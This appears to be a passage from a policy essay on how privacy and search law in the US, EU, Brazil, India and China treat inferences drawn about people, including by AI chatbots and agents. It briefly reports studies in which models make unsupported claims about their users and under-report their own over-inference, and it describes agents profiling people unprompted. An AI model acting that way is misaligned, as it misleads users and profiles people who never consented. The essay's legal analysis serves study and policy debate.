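The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) of 2018 treats an inference as personal information if a business draws it from other personal details "to create a profile about a consumer", which may cover their preferences, behaviour, attitudes or intelligence, among other things. The Act also entitles people to the "specific pieces" of personal information that a business has collected about them. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Attorney General Issues Opinion Interpreting "Inferences" Under CCPA* (2022), the Act did not make clear whether businesses had to hand over inferences they had generated themselves.

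*Opinion No. 20-303* (Bonta and Lee, 2022), an official opinion from California's attorney general's office, concluded that the state's privacy law requires businesses to disclose their inferences about a consumer who asks for them. According to the law firm WilmerHale (2022), this applies only if the inference comes from information that the law treats as personal and the business uses the inference to build a profile. A shop that works out a customer's full postcode to deliver a parcel need not disclose it, because the shop has not built a profile. Businesses can keep the trade secrets behind an inference, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2022). Under this reading, Target would have to tell a Californian shopper that it had marked her as probably pregnant, but not how its scoring works.

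Other rights are less certain. Before the opinion came out, Holder (2020) argued in *What We Don't Know They Know* that some Californian rights reach only information collected directly from the consumer. The right to deletion has this limit, so a business could refuse to delete its own guess, but the right to correction, which voters added in 2020, does not. Californians can dispute an inference more easily than they can erase it, whereas Custers and Vrabec read the GDPR as making inferences easier to erase than to dispute.

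The CCPA doesn't count publicly available information as personal. Since 2023 this exclusion has covered anything a business reasonably believes the consumer lawfully made available to the general public, as well as government records and material from widely distributed media. A Californian's public complaint about her commute would normally fall outside the Act, but it is less clear whether a company's inference about where she lives would too. According to a commentary for IAPP by Jennifer Dickey, a lawyer, the attorney general's office issued an opinion that businesses must disclose inferences they use to profile people, even when those inferences come from public information. But California courts don't have to follow that opinion, which predates the wider exclusion. A company that profiles people only from their public posts could still argue that its inferences fail the first condition.

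California's rules on automated decisions took effect in January 2026, although businesses that already use such systems have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules apply when software replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgement in decisions about loans, housing, education, jobs or health care. Advertising doesn't count as such a decision. Businesses must tell people beforehand, explain the result on request and, with some exceptions, let them opt out.

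The same rules also require a business to assess the risks before it uses automated processing to infer traits such as health, reliability or economic situation from systematic observation of its employees, job applicants or students. The business must do the same before inferring traits from someone's presence at a sensitive place, such as a pharmacy or a place of worship. This requirement is the nearest American equivalent to the advance justification that Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed, but the business does the assessment itself and the person gets no right to challenge its reasoning.

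### Washington and Colorado

Washington's My Health My Data Act of 2023 is narrower than the CCPA but stricter. It protects information about a person's physical or mental health, including facts "derived or extrapolated from nonhealth information" by algorithms or machine learning. A retailer's pregnancy score is therefore health data even if the retailer calculated it from lotion purchases. A company needs consent to collect health data that isn't necessary for a service the person requested, and a separate signed authorisation to sell health data. People can see and delete their data, and they can sue over violations. The CCPA mostly allows lawsuits only after data breaches.

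Washington's Act also excludes information that people have lawfully made public. A company that infers depression from someone's public posts could claim that exclusion, and the person could reply that she never published the diagnosis. The Act doesn't settle this dispute.

Colorado's privacy rules define "sensitive data inferences" as conclusions about a person's race, religion, health, sexuality or citizenship. For example, a company might use location data to work out that someone visited a mosque, and infer their religion from that. A company needs consent to draw such an inference unless the person is over 13, the purpose would be obvious to them, and the company deletes the inference within 24 hours without sharing it.

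Dickey objects that a company can't ask someone's permission, or tell them what it has inferred, if it has never dealt with them and can't identify them. This objection is weak for a retailer's own customers, but stronger for the friends and relatives who appear in the files of an assistant like Meta's Muse, because they never had an account through which anyone could ask them.

### The Federal Trade Commission

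At the federal level, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair business practices. In December 2024 it accused Gravy Analytics, which traded in phone location data, of selling data on people's movements without proper consent. It also alleged that the company had unfairly sold sensitive characteristics inferred from that data, such as medical decisions, political activities and religious views.

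Andrew Ferguson, a commissioner who became the agency's chair the following month, supported the case but dissented on that charge. He argued that the law can restrict how a company obtains data but doesn't limit the conclusions the company draws from data it obtained lawfully. This is close to Mainz's Inference Principle. Gravy Analytics settled, so no court ruled on the disagreement, and the case is weak evidence that the FTC would pursue a company for inference alone.

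### Is a conclusion a search?

In 1992 federal agents pointed a thermal camera at Danny Kyllo's home in Oregon from a car across the street. The garage roof and a side wall were unusually warm. The agents correctly inferred that Kyllo was growing marijuana under powerful lamps, and they used the readings to help obtain a warrant. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that using the camera was itself a search.

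The dissenters argued that the heat had already left the house and that the agents had learned about the inside only by inference. The majority replied that this did not excuse the measurement, because otherwise officers could avoid the Fourth Amendment by collecting raw readings and reasoning from them. But the majority agreed that "an inference is not a search".

Police who need a warrant to collect something can't avoid that requirement by collecting fragments and having a model combine them. But drawing inferences from material they already hold lawfully is probably not a search, however much the inferences reveal. For example, an officer who reads a pseudonymous account and asks a model who wrote it has collected only public posts.

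The Court also limited its ruling to technology that is "not in general public use". Under that test, it would be hard to object to police using a chatbot that anyone can use. Cheaper tools may therefore weaken Americans' protection, whereas in Europe they tend to widen the law's reach by making more data count as personal.

### The mosaic theory

Other cases concern the number of observations. In *United States v. Maynard* (2010), police had tracked a suspect's car by GPS for four weeks. Anyone could have seen any one of his trips, but a federal appeals court held that the tracking was a search because no stranger would see all of them, and together they revealed far more than each did separately. In the court's example, one visit to a gynaecologist reveals little about a woman, but a visit to a baby-supply shop a few weeks later suggests that she is pregnant. Legal scholars call this the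 mosaic theory.

The Supreme Court decided the same case in 2012, as *United States v. Jones*, mainly on the ground that the police had trespassed by attaching the device. Five justices also thought that tracking the car for so long invaded a reasonable expectation of privacy.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court held that police conducted a search when they obtained seven days of a robbery suspect's phone location records from a phone company without a warrant. The government objected that the records were imprecise, placing the phone somewhere in an area of up to four square miles. The Court answered that police could combine them with other information to deduce where Carpenter had been, and repeated that a search is still a search when police have to infer facts from what they collect. The Court also treated practical obscurity as worth protecting. Before digital records,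 following someone for a long time was so difficult and expensive that police rarely did it, so people could reasonably expect that nobody would.

The most recent case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). After a man robbed a credit union in Virginia, police obtained a warrant ordering Google to hand over data on every phone within 150 metres around the time of the robbery. Google first gave them the movements of 19 unnamed users. The police narrowed the list to nine and then three, and Google named those three. One was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had arrived about ten minutes before the robbery.

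Six U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed in June that obtaining two hours of Chatrie's location data was a search. The government had argued that such a short period reveals little. The Court replied that a single trip to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a defence lawyer can be private, and that Fourth Amendment protection doesn't depend on how much information officers obtain. It also rejected the argument that Chatrie had given up his privacy by sharing his location with Google, comparing the data to emails, documents and photographs that people keep on a company's servers but reasonably regard as their own.

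Critics of the mosaic theory had long complained that nobody could say how many days of tracking turn ordinary observation into a search. The majority in *Chatrie* raised a similar objection to the government's position, asking whether police who could freely take six hours of data could take another six after a short break. The majority gave more weight to the database police can choose from than to the amount of data they take, which makes the rule easier to apply to companies that hold detailed records about their users.

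The ruling probably also means that police need a warrant to get a user's conversations from a chatbot provider, or the profile the provider has inferred from them, because those conversations resemble emails and documents at least as closely as Google's location records did. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) suggests that the case may also affect demands for the names of everyone who searched for a particular phrase.

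Chatrie himself will probably gain nothing, because courts can admit evidence that police gathered in good faith under a warrant that later proves defective. The Court also left open whether a warrant like the one in his case can be valid. Justice Alito, dissenting, pointed out that Google now keeps the location records on users' own phones.

### Licence-plate cameras

In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), the Supreme Court held that drivers can't reasonably expect privacy in their movements on public roads. *Chatrie* distinguished cars on public roads from phones, which people carry into homes and doctors' surgeries. Judges now disagree about whether *Knotts* applies to networks of cameras that photograph number plates.

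The best-known network belongs to the company Flock Safety. It stores pictures of passing cars with the time, place and details such as make and model. Police can search for one car, or for every car that passed through an area at a given time.

Norfolk, Virginia, has more than 170 of these cameras, according to the Institute for Justice (2025), a law firm that is suing the city. A federal judge let the case proceed in 2025, but in January 2026 the court ruled for the city, holding that the programme was not a search in the constitutional sense. Parsi (2026) criticises the decision in *ALPRs and the Fourth Amendment*. The case was before a federal appeals court in July, and WV MetroNews' *Does Chatrie Put Flock Cameras on Constitutional Thin Ice?* (2026) points out that the appeal judges, unlike the trial court, can take *Chatrie* into account. In September a federal court in California reached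 the same conclusion as the Norfolk trial court about searches of Flock's database.

A federal judge in Oklahoma, Sara Hill, reached the opposite conclusion in October. Reason's *Judge says warrantless Flock search violated driver's Fourth Amendment rights* (2026) describes how a deputy sheriff, Freddie Alaniz, looked up a woman's car as it passed on the highway. He gave "traffic violation" and "investigation" as his reasons, but all he knew was that the car had a California plate. Flock's database returned more than fifty sightings of the car across several states over a month. Hill wrote that people might expect a friend to mention seeing their car near a shop, but would not expect a stranger to produce a log of their movements over the past 30 days. She excluded the evidence found in the car.

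In November, Judge Bill Lewis in Alabama refused to follow Hill's ruling. He reasoned that Flock records a driver only when the car passes a camera, and that a court can't rule on what the network might become (Sanders, 2026, *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*). Flock says Hill's ruling goes against most similar cases, including recent ones in Oklahoma, and expects a higher court to overturn it.

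Lewis has a point about density. Fifty sightings in a month is fewer than two a day, while Carpenter's phone company logged his location about 101 times a day and Google's system typically logged locations 720 times a day. But two hours of Google's data contain only about 60 readings, close to the month's total in Oklahoma, and the Supreme Court held that the small amount made no difference. Lewis's better argument is that the cameras record only public roads, a fact the Court used to distinguish *Knotts*.

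Two weeks before the Alabama ruling, Tokson (2026) argued in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use* that recent federal and state cases show the cameras to be unconstitutional. That was too confident, because trial courts were still reaching opposite results. Tokson also reports that more than 80 cities have cancelled or declined to renew contracts for plate readers, and that officers have used them to stalk women in numerous cases. In May 2025, Texas authorities searched 83,000 cameras nationwide for a woman who they said had given herself an abortion. The sheriff said that her family feared she would bleed to death and that his officers wanted to get her to a hospital. The search included cameras in states where abortion is legal.

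### AI tools that gather nothing new

AI tools that work from public or lawfully obtained material are harder to challenge than a camera network. Suppose police find a picture of a bedroom on a suspect's public profile and upload it to Raven, the tool that tries to match rooms to addresses. They have not put a sensor near the house or demanded records about its owner, so under *Kyllo* the address is a conclusion from material they were free to look at.

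Under the mosaic theory, a defendant could argue that compiling and analysing public material becomes a search once it reveals enough. *Carpenter* offers some support, because the Court objected to police easily getting information that used to take great effort to collect. But *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* both concerned records that companies held about their customers, and the Court has not extended them to material that people published. A dossier assembled from a protester's posts therefore has much less protection than two hours of the protester's phone location data, even if the dossier reveals more.

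### Practical obscurity in public records

The Supreme Court protected a compilation of public facts in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989), the best-known source of the term "practical obscurity". Journalists had used the Freedom of Information Act to ask the FBI for the criminal record of Charles Medico, whose family's company had allegedly obtained defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. Much of what the FBI held would have been public at a courthouse or police station somewhere.

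The Court held that the FBI could refuse. It saw "a vast difference" between records scattered around the country and a computerised summary in one place. A person could therefore have a privacy interest in the summary even if each entry was public.

The decision concerns only what federal agencies must release, so it doesn't stop a journalist, a landlord or an AI agent from collecting the same entries elsewhere. Its reasoning also relies on the entries being hard to compile, which is less true when an agent can assemble a similar summary for $70.

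### Brazil, India and China

Under Article 12 of Brazil's 2018 general data protection law, data used to form a behavioural profile of an identified person may count as personal data, even if they would otherwise count as anonymous. The law's stricter rules on sensitive data also cover processing that reveals a sensitive fact and could harm the person, which resembles the European approach to indirect disclosure. A company doesn't need consent to use data that people have manifestly made public, but those people keep their other rights. People can also ask for a review of decisions based solely on automated processing, including those that define their personal, professional, consumer or credit profile.

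India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 does much less for people who post online. It does not apply to personal data that someone has made public themselves, and its example is a woman who shares personal details on social media while blogging her views. The Act defines personal data broadly enough to include an inference, but someone who scrapes the blogger's posts and infers her religion could argue that the exemption covers both the scraping and the inference. She could answer, as Rumbold and Wilson would, that she published the posts and not her religion. Even if she won, her right to a summary of her data applies only to organisations to which she has given consent, and a scraper has never asked for it. Under the timetable the government published in November 2025, the Act's main duties don't begin until May 2027.

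China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 regulates the use of inferences more closely than their creation. It sets rules for automated decision-making, which it defines as using software to analyse a person's habits, interests, finances, health or credit and make a decision. Companies must make these decisions fairly, may not use them to charge people unreasonably different prices, and must let people refuse personalised marketing. Anyone significantly affected by a decision can demand an explanation and refuse a purely automated result. Separate 2022 rules require recommendation services to let users choose or delete the labels that describe their personal characteristics, which gives users direct control over some inferences.

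Chinese companies may make reasonable use of information a person has published unless that person refuses, but they need consent if the use would significantly affect the person. This is a sensible middle position between India's exemption and a ban, though the regulator has wide discretion over what counts as "reasonable". The law restrains the state far less than it restrains companies.

The table compares these rules with each other and with the GDPR. The Washington rule covers only health information, and the Fourth Amendment restricts only government officials.

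| Law | Is an inference covered? | Is public source material excluded? | Is there a right to see the inference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR | Yes | No | Yes, if the controller holds it |
| California: CCPA | Yes, if used to build a profile | Yes, though the 2022 opinion covers inferences from it | Yes, but not the trade secrets behind it |
| Washington: health data law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Colorado: privacy law and rules | Yes, with stricter rules for sensitive traits | Yes | Yes |
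| US: Fourth Amendment | No, only the gathering of evidence | Largely | No |
| Brazil: data protection law | Yes, including behavioural profiles of identified people | No, but use needs no consent | Yes |
| India: 2023 Act | Probably | Yes, if the person published it | Only from organisations the person gave consent to |
| China: 2021 law | Yes | No, but reasonable use needs no consent | Yes |

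## Which uses escape the rules, and what would close the gaps?

Companies that profile people in Europe are rarely exempt from the law, but many escape it in practice. The law may not apply at all to intelligence agencies or to a private person using a chatbot. The table compares four uses of inference on the same questions under EU law, which covers inferred facts more fully than most laws do.

| Use | Who is responsible? | On what legal basis? | Must they tell the person? | What remedy exists? |
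|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stalker with a chatbot | The stalker, unless an exemption for private life applies, and the provider for its own part | None | Yes, if the GDPR applies | Police and courts |
| A broker profiling a million accounts | The broker | Legitimate interests at best, explicit consent for sensitive traits | Yes, unless it takes disproportionate effort | Objection, deletion, compensation |
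| Police locating a photograph | The police force | A law that gives it the task | Yes, but it can delay or withhold the notice | Regulator or court |
| An assistant inferring its user's age or illness | The provider | Legitimate interests or a legal duty for age, explicit consent for illness | Yes | Correction, objection, deletion |

### The stalker and the household exemption

Suppose a man uploads a picture from his former partner's public profile and asks a chatbot which street it shows. The GDPR doesn't apply to what an individual does in "a purely personal or household activity", and he could claim this exemption.

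The CJEU reads the household exemption narrowly. Bodil Lindqvist, a volunteer in a Swedish parish, made web pages about her fellow volunteers and mentioned that one had injured her foot and was working half-time. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the Court held that publishing on the internet to an indefinite number of people is not a household activity. In *Ryneš* (2014), a Czech man had put a camera on his house after vandals broke his windows. The camera also recorded the public footpath and the entrance of the house opposite, so the exemption didn't cover him, although the Court accepted that protecting his home could be a legitimate interest. Both cases arose under the GDPR's predecessor, which had the same exemption.

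A stalker who posts someone's home address online loses the GDPR's exemption for purely personal activity. It is less clear whether a stalker who keeps the address to himself also loses it. In *Jehovan todistajat* (2018), about notes that Jehovah's Witnesses took on people they visited, the EU Court of Justice said that an activity isn't purely personal if it is directed outwards from the private setting of the person doing it. Hunting for another person's home fits that description better than keeping an address book does, so a court would probably hold that the GDPR applies.

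Applying the GDPR to the stalker would achieve little. It would require him to write to the woman within a month and tell her what he had worked out about her. Narrowing the household exemption further would also catch people it ought to protect. A mother who asked a chatbot about her son's rash, for example, would become a controller of health data.

Criminal law fits this case better, but it mostly covers repeated behaviour. A 2024 EU directive on violence against women, which member states must implement by June 2027, makes it a crime to track someone repeatedly or continuously by digital means if this is likely to cause serious harm. A man who looks up one address has not tracked anyone repeatedly. The AI Act puts duties on "deployers" of AI systems, but its definition of the term, quoted in *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), excludes anyone using a system for "a personal non-professional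 activity". American state privacy laws don't cover him either, because they regulate businesses.

The company behind the chatbot is easier to regulate. According to the GDPR's preamble, the regulation still applies to companies that provide the means for other people's household activities, so the provider can't use its customer's exemption. But it is unclear what the GDPR requires the provider to do about a customer like this one.

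### The broker

Lermen and colleagues paid $1 to $4 per account, so at that rate a broker could try to put names to a million accounts for $1 million to $4 million. Lermen and colleagues write that their methods would already work on entire platforms with enough computing power.

Such a broker has no exemption in Europe, and regulators and courts have already applied the rules to similar companies. Austria's postal service used social and demographic data to estimate Austrians' political sympathies, so that it could sell addresses for election advertising. One man was offended to learn that it had assigned him a strong affinity with a particular party, and he claimed €1,000, a sum few people will go to court over. In *UI v Österreichische Post* (2023), the CJEU held that he had to show that the breach had harmed him, however minor the harm.

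The duty to tell people also works when someone enforces it. Bisnode, a data company, copied details of millions of Polish business owners from public registers but told only those whose email addresses it held. It argued that writing to everyone else would cost too much. Poland's regulator fined it about €220,000 in 2019, though a court later narrowed the decision. Of the roughly 90,000 people Bisnode did tell, more than 12,000 objected. If the others had been told and had objected at the same rate, there would have been several hundred thousand more objections.

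Clearview AI, an American company that built a search engine for faces from billions of photographs it collected from the web, is the best example of existing rules failing. Regulators in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands have fined it more than €90 million in total. Clearview has no office in the EU, disputes that it has to comply, and appears not to have paid. A new ban on profiling would be just as hard to enforce against a company like this. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024), in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, argue that enforcement is weak more generally because violations are hard to prove, often do little damage to each person and rarely reach a court.

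### The police force

Regulators have had more success against Clearview's European customers. In 2021 Sweden's regulator fined the national police 2.5 million kronor (about €250,000) because officers had used Clearview without authorisation. It also ordered the police to inform the people whose pictures officers had uploaded, as far as confidentiality rules allowed.

When police use a tool like Raven to find the flat in a photograph, a separate EU directive applies instead of the GDPR. Police need a national law that gives them the task, and the data must be necessary for that task. The force can delay or withhold notice to protect an investigation, but the person can then ask the regulator to check on their behalf.

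These rules protect the suspect better than the suspect's neighbours. Officers may also investigate the wrong addresses on Raven's list, and the people who live there are unlikely to hear of it. The AI Act's list of high-risk police tools includes tools that assess the reliability of evidence or profile people during investigations. It doesn't mention tools that work out where someone took a picture, so a vendor could argue the stricter duties don't apply.

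The rules cover intelligence agencies even less, because the GDPR and the AI Act both exclude national security. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* (2026) concludes that agencies appear to use AI to gather and interpret vast amounts of public and private data, almost entirely in secret. It adds that UK governments have kept exempting the agencies from many rules even when regulating AI.

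### The assistant that guesses its user's age

In January 2026, OpenAI began predicting whether ChatGPT accounts belong to people under 18. The EU rollout was due some weeks later because of regional requirements, according to Panzer (2026) in *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* lists signals such as the account's age, the times of day the person is active, usage patterns and the user's stated age. OpenAI's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also includes the general topics people talk about.

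If the system flags an adult as possibly under 18, it moves the account to a version for teenagers, which limits content such as graphic violence and sexual roleplay and shows no advertisements. This can happen even if the user gave an adult date of birth at sign-up. OpenAI emails the user, who can correct the mistake by sending a live selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company. Persona deletes these within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an age estimate.

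OpenAI's age guesses are handled better than most inferences, because the company tells people what it has concluded and lets them dispute it. But the account settings show only the resulting category, not the clues behind it. Users can stop OpenAI from guessing their age by verifying it, which requires disclosing their actual age and isn't possible on every account. They can also email an objection to OpenAI.

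OpenAI admits that its age prediction is "not perfect", and its help page gives no error rate. A 1% error rate would put a million of every 100 million adults in the teenage version. Most would lose little, so the GDPR's rules on automated decisions probably don't apply. Mistaking a 14-year-old for an adult matters more, and nobody is likely to report it, because the teenager receives no email and has little reason to complain.

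An inferred illness is more sensitive than an inferred age, but assistants seldom handle it with the extra care this calls for. A model can conclude from someone's messages that they are depressed and include this in an answer or a memory file without marking it as a guess. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) tested 12 models on writing about their users and judged 143,616 claims. The share that went beyond the evidence ranged from 27% for concrete tasks, such as choosing a gift, to 59% for imaginative ones, such as describing the user's flat. Unsupported claims can build up in the assistant's memory. Asking the models to check themselves would not solve this, because the models that reported the least over-inference tended to do the most.

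OpenAI's procedure for age would also be a reasonable starting point for illness, but people should be able to get a guess about their health deleted without sending a medical certificate.

### Who answers for a model's answer?

With a consumer chatbot, it isn't obvious who the controller is, because the user chooses whom to ask about and what to ask, while the provider chooses the model, its safeguards and what data to keep. When a business builds its own product on a provider's model, the provider usually acts on the business's instructions, and the business has most of the duties.

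The company that trained a model may have no legal duty to the person the model is used to make guesses about. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises a European Data Protection Board opinion that the GDPR covers a model if people can extract personal data from it, which regulators must assess case by case. A model that wasn't trained on the Melbourne commuter's comment contains nothing of hers to extract. If the developer released the model for anyone to download and somebody else runs it, the developer takes no part in guessing about her. CERRE recommends that the European Commission coordinate how the GDPR and the AI Act divide responsibilities over an AI system's life.

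Courts have been more willing to hold companies responsible for what their systems produce on request. In *Google Spain* (2014), the CJEU held that a search engine is a controller for the results it lists when someone searches for a person's name, even though other people wrote the pages. It reasoned partly that the list gives anyone a more or less detailed profile of the person, which would otherwise have been very hard to put together. People can ask Google to remove results from searches for their name. A company whose chatbot writes the profile itself has a weaker argument against being held responsible than one whose search engine lists links.

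A regional court in Munich took a similar view of generated text in 2026. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had falsely associated two publishing companies with scams. Techdirt reports that the court treated the summaries as Google's own statements, partly because the AI had drawn connections that none of the linked sources contained. The court was able to act against these false inferences under existing law, without any rule about AI. But the ruling is a temporary injunction about false claims about companies. A true inference that one user sees in private would need a different legal argument.

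A US federal appeals court held in August that a person, not an AI agent, does the "accessing" under the federal hacking law. According to Techdirt, it is hard to work out which person. Privacy law has the same problem when a user gives an agent a vague goal and the agent profiles someone to reach it without being told to.

### Answers filed under someone else's name

When someone asks a chatbot to infer something about another person, the provider usually keeps the answer for a while in the asker's chat history. The woman in the stalking case can ask the provider for her data, but the provider would have to search everyone's conversations to find it. That search would itself intrude on users' privacy, and it might miss the answer if the answer contained only a street name. If the stalker ran a downloaded model on his own computer, no company would have a record of the answer.

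Requiring records from people who ask questions as part of their job is more realistic. Under the AI Act, organisations that use high-risk systems, including those for hiring, will have to keep the systems' automatic logs for at least six months and tell applicants that they are using such a system. If a recruiter asked one about an applicant's politics, there would then be a record even after the recruiter closed the window. It is uncertain how far these rules cover an ordinary chatbot that a recruiter consults informally.

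Some people never learn that anyone has profiled them, because the data came from somebody else. In an example from Dickey's commentary for IAPP, Alice agrees to share health data from a wearable device. A model uses the data to identify a raised cancer risk in her postcode, and an insurer looks more closely at her neighbour Bob. He gets no notice, and his rights don't help him until the company recognises him as someone whose data it holds.

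Dickey suggests that organisations assess in advance whether their models will draw conclusions about outsiders. Under European law, regulators can also investigate without a complaint, and the GDPR lets member states allow organisations to bring cases without a named victim. Using these powers more often would do more for outsiders than giving them another individual right.

### Regulating harm instead of data type

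The American legal scholar Daniel Solove argues in *Data Is What Data Does* (2024) that lawmakers should stop giving extra protection to listed types of data. He reasons that if data count as sensitive whenever someone could infer something sensitive from them, all personal data are probably sensitive. He wants protections to be proportionate instead to the harm and risk of collecting, using and passing on data.

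Rules based on harm suit inference well. The same address is harmless when a family uses it to find a missing relative but dangerous when a stalker uses it, and a label on the data can't distinguish the two uses. But companies can check a list of sensitive data more easily than they can predict harm, and people may struggle to prove harm, as the Austrian claimant had to.

In the United States, free speech law also limits rules about how data is used. Vermont barred drug companies from marketing drugs to doctors using records of what each doctor prescribed, unless the doctor agreed, but it let researchers and others use the records. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck the law down 6–3 because it singled out particular speakers and messages. The Court suggested Vermont would have had a stronger case if the law had allowed disclosure only in a few narrow circumstances.

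A law that stopped advertisers from inferring pregnancy but let researchers do it would closely resemble Vermont's. Solove's approach is legally safer when the law targets what someone does to a person. American law has long prohibited employers from rejecting applicants for being pregnant, whether they learned of the pregnancy from a doctor's note or a model.

### Purpose limits for trained models

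Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want to regulate the model before anyone applies it. In their example, psychiatric patients let a hospital use recordings of their voices for research, and the researchers train a model that recognises depression from speech. Since the model's parameters identify none of the patients, the GDPR doesn't restrict its sale to an insurer. The insurer runs it on people who phone its hotline. The GDPR applies to each of those predictions, but applicants who refuse consent may not get a policy. heise online's *AI models* reports that one company already offers employers software for spotting depressed job applicants by their voices. The AI Act's ban on reading emotions at work may not cover this software, because depression is an illness rather than an emotion.

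Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose barring anyone from training, using or transferring a model for purposes other than those its training data were collected for. Anyone training on an anonymised dataset would have to trace its original purpose, and developers whose models could be reused in high-risk ways would have to register with a regulator. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier acknowledge that many scholars think purpose limits hinder discovery, but reply that volunteers will keep supplying data only if they can trust what happens to it.

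The proposal would work well for a specialised model trained on data from a known source. It fits general models badly, because they are trained on web pages that people wrote for many different reasons, and the same model can both draft a letter and guess where a commuter lives. It would also be hard to enforce on open-weight models once people have downloaded copies.

### Limits on mass analysis of public data

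Paleka and colleagues warn that, without legal limits, AI gives governments and others "unprecedented power over the speech and privacy of individuals". ifanr concludes from their study that the law should cover large-scale automated collection and analysis of public information, and that platforms should reconsider how long they keep users' data and how much of it they show.

Europe has already accepted one limit on the reuse of public data. Tax records are public in Finland, and in 2002 a newspaper there published the incomes of 1.2 million people. An associated company then offered the details by text message. Finnish authorities prohibited publication on that scale, and in 2017 the European Court of Human Rights found, by 15 votes to 2, that the ban did not violate freedom of expression. Everyone could still look up a neighbour's income at the tax office, so the decision protected only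 practical obscurity, the difficulty of finding information that is technically public.

An American court might well decide such a case differently after *Sorrell*. But in 2021 an Illinois state court rejected Clearview's free speech argument for dismissing a lawsuit against it, and Clearview settled the next year by agreeing to stop selling its database to most private companies nationwide.

Human rights investigators have a strong objection to a limit based on volume alone, because groups that document wars collect and sort many thousands of public videos with the help of automated tools. A limit on building profiles of private individuals would interfere with them much less than a limit on analysing public posts, since most of their work is about events. They would still need an exception to identify perpetrators, which others might try to exploit. The Finnish case shows that a business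 selling personal details can call itself a newspaper.

### Testing models before release

According to ifanr, Paleka and colleagues think AI companies should treat intrusive investigation of ordinary people as a serious form of misuse and test for it before releasing a model, as they do for cyberattacks. Such testing could be added to the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which names four dangers that makers of the most advanced models should assess, including cyberattacks. Profiling isn't among the four, but companies that sign the code must also look for other large-scale risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

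Such a test is awkward to run because invented people leave no trail on the web. A company needs real volunteers who agree to be investigated, and Paleka and colleagues' comparison with human investigators had only seven. The results also depend on the agent built around the model, which outsiders can improve after release. A high score also doesn't settle what the company should do, since refusing such requests would turn away journalists too. Publishing the score would still warn platforms and regulators about what the next model can do, and what open-weight models could do once they catch up with it.

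Privacy International makes a similar case for photographs in its February report on geolocation. The UK's AI Security Institute funded the project behind it, a collaboration with three universities. Privacy International calls for harmonised approaches to assessing, reducing and governing the risks, and acknowledges that the ability to locate photographs also supports investigative journalism. Harmonised rules could stop providers from choosing the most lenient country, but would do nothing about a downloaded model. They would also have to define the provider's duties to the person in the picture, who is not its customer.

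### What counts as a reasonable inference?

Several of these proposals, like the proposed right to reasonable inferences, depend on separating acceptable inferences from unacceptable ones. A minimum accuracy requirement would not separate them. A precision of 15.5% is indefensible for accusing people of fraud, but may be good enough for deciding whom to invite to a free health check. An inference can also be completely accurate and still be unacceptable, as when a stalker makes it.

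Lawmakers could instead ban specific combinations of inference and use, as the AI Act does for guessing sexuality from faces. Predicting pregnancy or depression to choose between job applicants would be an obvious candidate, whatever data the employer used. A list of bans would always miss some new misuse, but employers could follow it, and a regulator could enforce it without proving how accurate the model was.
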